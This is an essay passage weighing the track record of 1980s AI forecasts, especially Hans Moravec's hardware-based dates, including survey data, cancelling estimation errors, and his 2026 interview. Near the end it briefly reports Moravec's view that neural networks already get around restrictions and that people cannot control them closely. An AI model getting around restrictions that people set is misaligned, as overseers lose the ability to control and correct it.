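### Dates that kept moving

Before setting out his 1988 dates, Moravec had expected in the 1970s that a machine would match the brain by about 1984, then by 1988, and then by 2000. A critic can fairly say that anyone who keeps postponing a date will eventually look right.

The mathematician I. J. Good also pushed his forecasts back. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced his predictions to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later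 than the date he had given in 1962.

After 1988, by contrast, Moravec barely changed his date for a machine with human abilities. It was about 2038 in *Mind Children*, 2040 in both his 1991 schedule and *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 *Wired* profile of him, and about 2038 in his 1998 paper. His date for a $1,000 computer as powerful as the brain moved earlier, from 2030 to the 2020s, even though he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. These dates don't fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that by 1998 Moravec might have been updating an argument that another ten years had made look worse.

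The dates stopped slipping once Moravec took ordinary research budgets seriously, which looks more like learning than evasion. But the three failed forecasts from the 1970s still count, and judging only the 1988 version leaves them out.

### Which forecasts people remember

The same problem arises when people choose between forecasters. If enough people publish dates, one of them will probably look good by chance. Moravec is famous today partly because his forecast did well, while few people remember that Robert Jastrow expected computers to begin matching the brain in the 1990s.

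This is hard to correct for because nobody kept a representative record. Muehlhauser examined a widely used collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection contains very few forecasts from researchers of the 1980s.

Muehlhauser also looked for surveys of experts. The earliest is from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence.

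| Answer in 1972 | Implied date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

He knew of no other such survey until 2005, so there is no way to tell how unusual the hardware forecasters' dates were among their colleagues in 1988. But the most common answer in 1972 was a date after 2022, and as far as anyone can tell in 2026, the people who gave it have not been wrong. They gave that answer without arguments based on the retina, price trends or the Connection Machine, so naming a decade in the twenty-first century does not by itself deserve much credit.

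Muehlhauser found that people also commonly exaggerate the best-known failures. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, is notorious for writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same text he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. A 1970 *Life* article quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky insisted that the journalist had made it up. Yudkowsky's 2010 date is a similar case, because it is a bolder claim than the one in the original text.

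The best defence of Moravec is that he made a claim that could be proved wrong, specifying the hardware's price and speed. Of the people who predicted when hardware would match the brain, he is the only one whose figures clearly held up. By contrast, John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take between five and 500 years. That forecast can't be proved wrong before 2477, and its range was too wide for anyone to use in planning.

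Moravec also deserves more credit for what he got right because his view was unusual in his field. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, because many had learned from the failed promises of the 1960s.

### Errors that cancelled

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from Moravec's 10^13 operations a second to Schwartz's 10^18. Moravec argued that exponential growth makes such differences matter little. If $1,000 bought a million operations a second in 1990 and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain in 2025 by his estimate and in 2050 by Schwartz's. A 25-year gap is small given that one estimate is 100,000 times the other, but it is still a long time.

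This argument also weakens the case for giving him credit. If nearly any guess about the brain leads to a date in the first half of the century, then a good date is poor evidence of a good guess. The errors can also cancel, which is how Waltz's hardware date of 2012 came to match the year of the ImageNet victory. His own measure, bits processed per second, shows how the numbers came out level:

1. Waltz thought that $20 million worth of computers had to become four million times faster. That takes 22 doublings.
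2. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet were about 710,000 times slower than his figure for the brain. Aiming for their speed instead removes 19 doublings and leaves fewer than three.
3. The cards cost about $1,000. Getting the same speed for one 20,000th of the price adds 14 doublings, for a total of 17.
4. Waltz expected computing power to double every year, so 17 doublings would have taken until 2004. They took about 18 months each, and 25 years altogether.

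His target was far higher than image recognition needed, which made his date too late. He also assumed a budget far larger than a graduate student's and a growth rate that was too fast, both of which made the date too early. Nobody could have known in advance that these errors would balance. Their sizes also depend on the unit. Measured in useful training operations instead of bits, price-performance did double about once a year between the Connection Machine and the graphics cards, because the Connection Machine did little useful neural-network work for the bits it processed.

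Anyone who used Moravec's date to plan for neural networks would have expected them much too late, because his two errors both delayed it. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power in 2030, 18 years after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Training AlexNet took about a trillion useful operations a second, a tenth of what he thought a brain needs, and using that figure moves his date to 2025. The other 13 years of the gap come from graphics cards, which put that much power into a $1,000 machine much sooner than he projected.

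### Running a brain and training a network

The forecasters estimated when computers would be powerful enough to run a brain, but deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, depended far more on the computing power available for training.

*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), written when a journalist was about to interview Moravec, raises the question of how much credit the forecasters deserve. Gwern drew up most of the questions with the help of language models, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro objected to the list and wrote its own. The model's questions included whether training or running a network is the better analogy to animal intelligence, and which part of the forecast was right and which was right by accident.

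The old target of matching the brain's computing power has some merit, because a computer that can run a brain can also train one if it has as long as a person does. At Moravec's estimate for the brain of 10^13 operations a second, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10^21 operations. That is three times what it took to train AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and about a fiftieth of what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. His estimate therefore implies a training total within the range where neural networks became impressive.

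But Moravec didn't make this calculation in 1988, and it works less well with other people's figures. Schwartz's estimate gives a total 100,000 times larger, more than any model up to Grok 4 used. GPT-3 also had much more training than Moravec's imaginary child, but still couldn't do many things that a 20-year-old finds easy.

Gwern asks whether the forecasts most underestimated raw speed, memory bandwidth, training data, better algorithms, energy or willingness to spend. Willingness to spend is a strong candidate. GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, and it arrived in 2020 because a company paid for that compute. On AlexNet's budget, the same amount would become affordable in about 2041 if price-performance doubled every 18 months, or about 2051 if it doubled every two years.

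Moravec had ruled this out because he saw no sense in using a supercomputer to imitate one person. He overlooked how much a developer could gain by copying a trained model. Training is expensive, but the same weights can then serve millions of users at once, so the cost per imitated person is quite small. In 1998 Moravec did describe copying trained programs into robots, but he still based his dates for human-level machines on the computers ordinary laboratories could buy.

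### What Moravec thinks now

Moravec had stayed out of public life for about two decades when he agreed to see Dan Kagan-Kans of *New York* magazine in April 2026. He was 77 and had retired from Seegrid, the robot company he co-founded. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, he was asked whether the 1988 prediction still held and said things were more or less on track and wouldn't take much longer.

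He also admitted to a large mistake. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, explains that he had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-built modules, with engineers writing the code for each ability and for what the machine was allowed to do. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data.

Moravec could easily have learned about neural networks, because Geoffrey Hinton worked on them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. But Moravec thought Hinton's ideas were silly. He told Kagan-Kans that the networks had reminded him of a cargo cult, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and expect real aeroplanes to land. In his view, Hinton was copying the look of the brain without understanding how it worked. Huxiu points out that other researchers had dismissed Moravec with almost the same argument, because he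 wanted to match the brain's power without first explaining intelligence.

This error affected Moravec's expectations about controlling machines as well as the design of the software. He had pictured machines as humanity's children, whose motives their makers would decide in every detail. He now thinks people will not be able to control neural networks that closely, and he cites the ways they already get around restrictions.

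According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans considered the method crude because it relied on rough estimates of how much computing power a dollar had bought in the past, a doubtful figure for the brain's computing power, and a projected trend that real progress followed only unevenly. But he called the emphasis on computing power brilliant and thought the prediction had turned out to be right, though Moravec himself said that sometimes one just gets lucky.

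"Hitting its target" overstates how well Moravec's forecasts held up. The $1,000 machine did arrive before 2028, the year Infobae gives for when his lines for human and artificial computing power cross. But his date for humanlike robots is still 12 years away, and his shorter-term predictions about robots did badly. He told Kagan-Kans that his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he hoped for in the 1980s.

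Kagan-Kans is more convincing about the emphasis on computing power. Moravec said that his disagreement with McCarthy, his supervisor at Stanford, over its importance was his main reason for writing for the public. Moravec was much closer than McCarthy to being right about what researchers would need, and he made his case decades before neural networks provided much evidence for it. Gwern, who later became one of his strongest admirers, once thought the idea seemed like numerology.

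But a useful forecaster needed to know both that computers were too slow and what kind of program would work on faster ones. Someone who followed Moravec's advice in 1988 would have waited for faster machines and then spent the money on hand-written robot software. Hillis chose neural networks, but his computer was far too slow for them. The best advice would have been to wait for faster machines, as Moravec recommended, and then use them to run neural networks.

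Gwern asks what a reader in 1988 should have looked for before siding with Moravec against most of the field's leaders. The reader could have looked at the historical price of computing, which anyone could check, and at the steady progress of chess programs. Both were good reasons to expect that faster machines would do more, but they would not have helped the reader guess that the successful programs would be neural networks, or whether the success would come in 2012 or 2030.

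### Dates still to come

The deadlines for several of the forecasts have not passed yet. The table includes two forecasts from 1990 and 1991 because they continue the arguments of the 1980s.

| Forecast | Date | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988, "human equivalence" | 2028 | Already met as a claim about hardware, if a graphics card counts; open as a claim about ability |
| Moravec 1988, robots working alongside people | About 2038 | Whether robots can see and move as well as people, and reason better |
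| de Garis 1989, brainlike use of the hardware | About 2029 to 2049 | Whether "brainlike" includes networks that only loosely resemble a brain |
| Kurzweil 1990, Turing test | 2020 to 2070 | Which version of the test counts as convincing |
| Moravec 1991, robots that also reason | 2040 | Whether one robot combines physical skill with general reasoning |

Waltz is not included because he gave no deadline for intelligent machines. He expected the work to last until "well beyond 2017", so no result after 2017 can clearly contradict him.

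De Garis and Kurzweil could both end up right because of how they worded their forecasts. Moravec took more of a risk, because his robot of 2038 has to match people physically, and a program that only writes and reasons won't be enough. By his own account, a satisfactory robot vacuum cleaner didn't arrive until the 2020s.

Some current forecasts are much earlier than Moravec's. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (November 2026), jefftk noted that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an "intelligence explosion" to begin in 2027. This is I. J. Good's term for machines designing better machines, which then design better ones still. The forecast is one group's estimate, and it is about AI research, not robots. If it proves correct, Moravec's date of 2038 will have been about a decade too late for intellectual work, and his robots may still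 be behind schedule.
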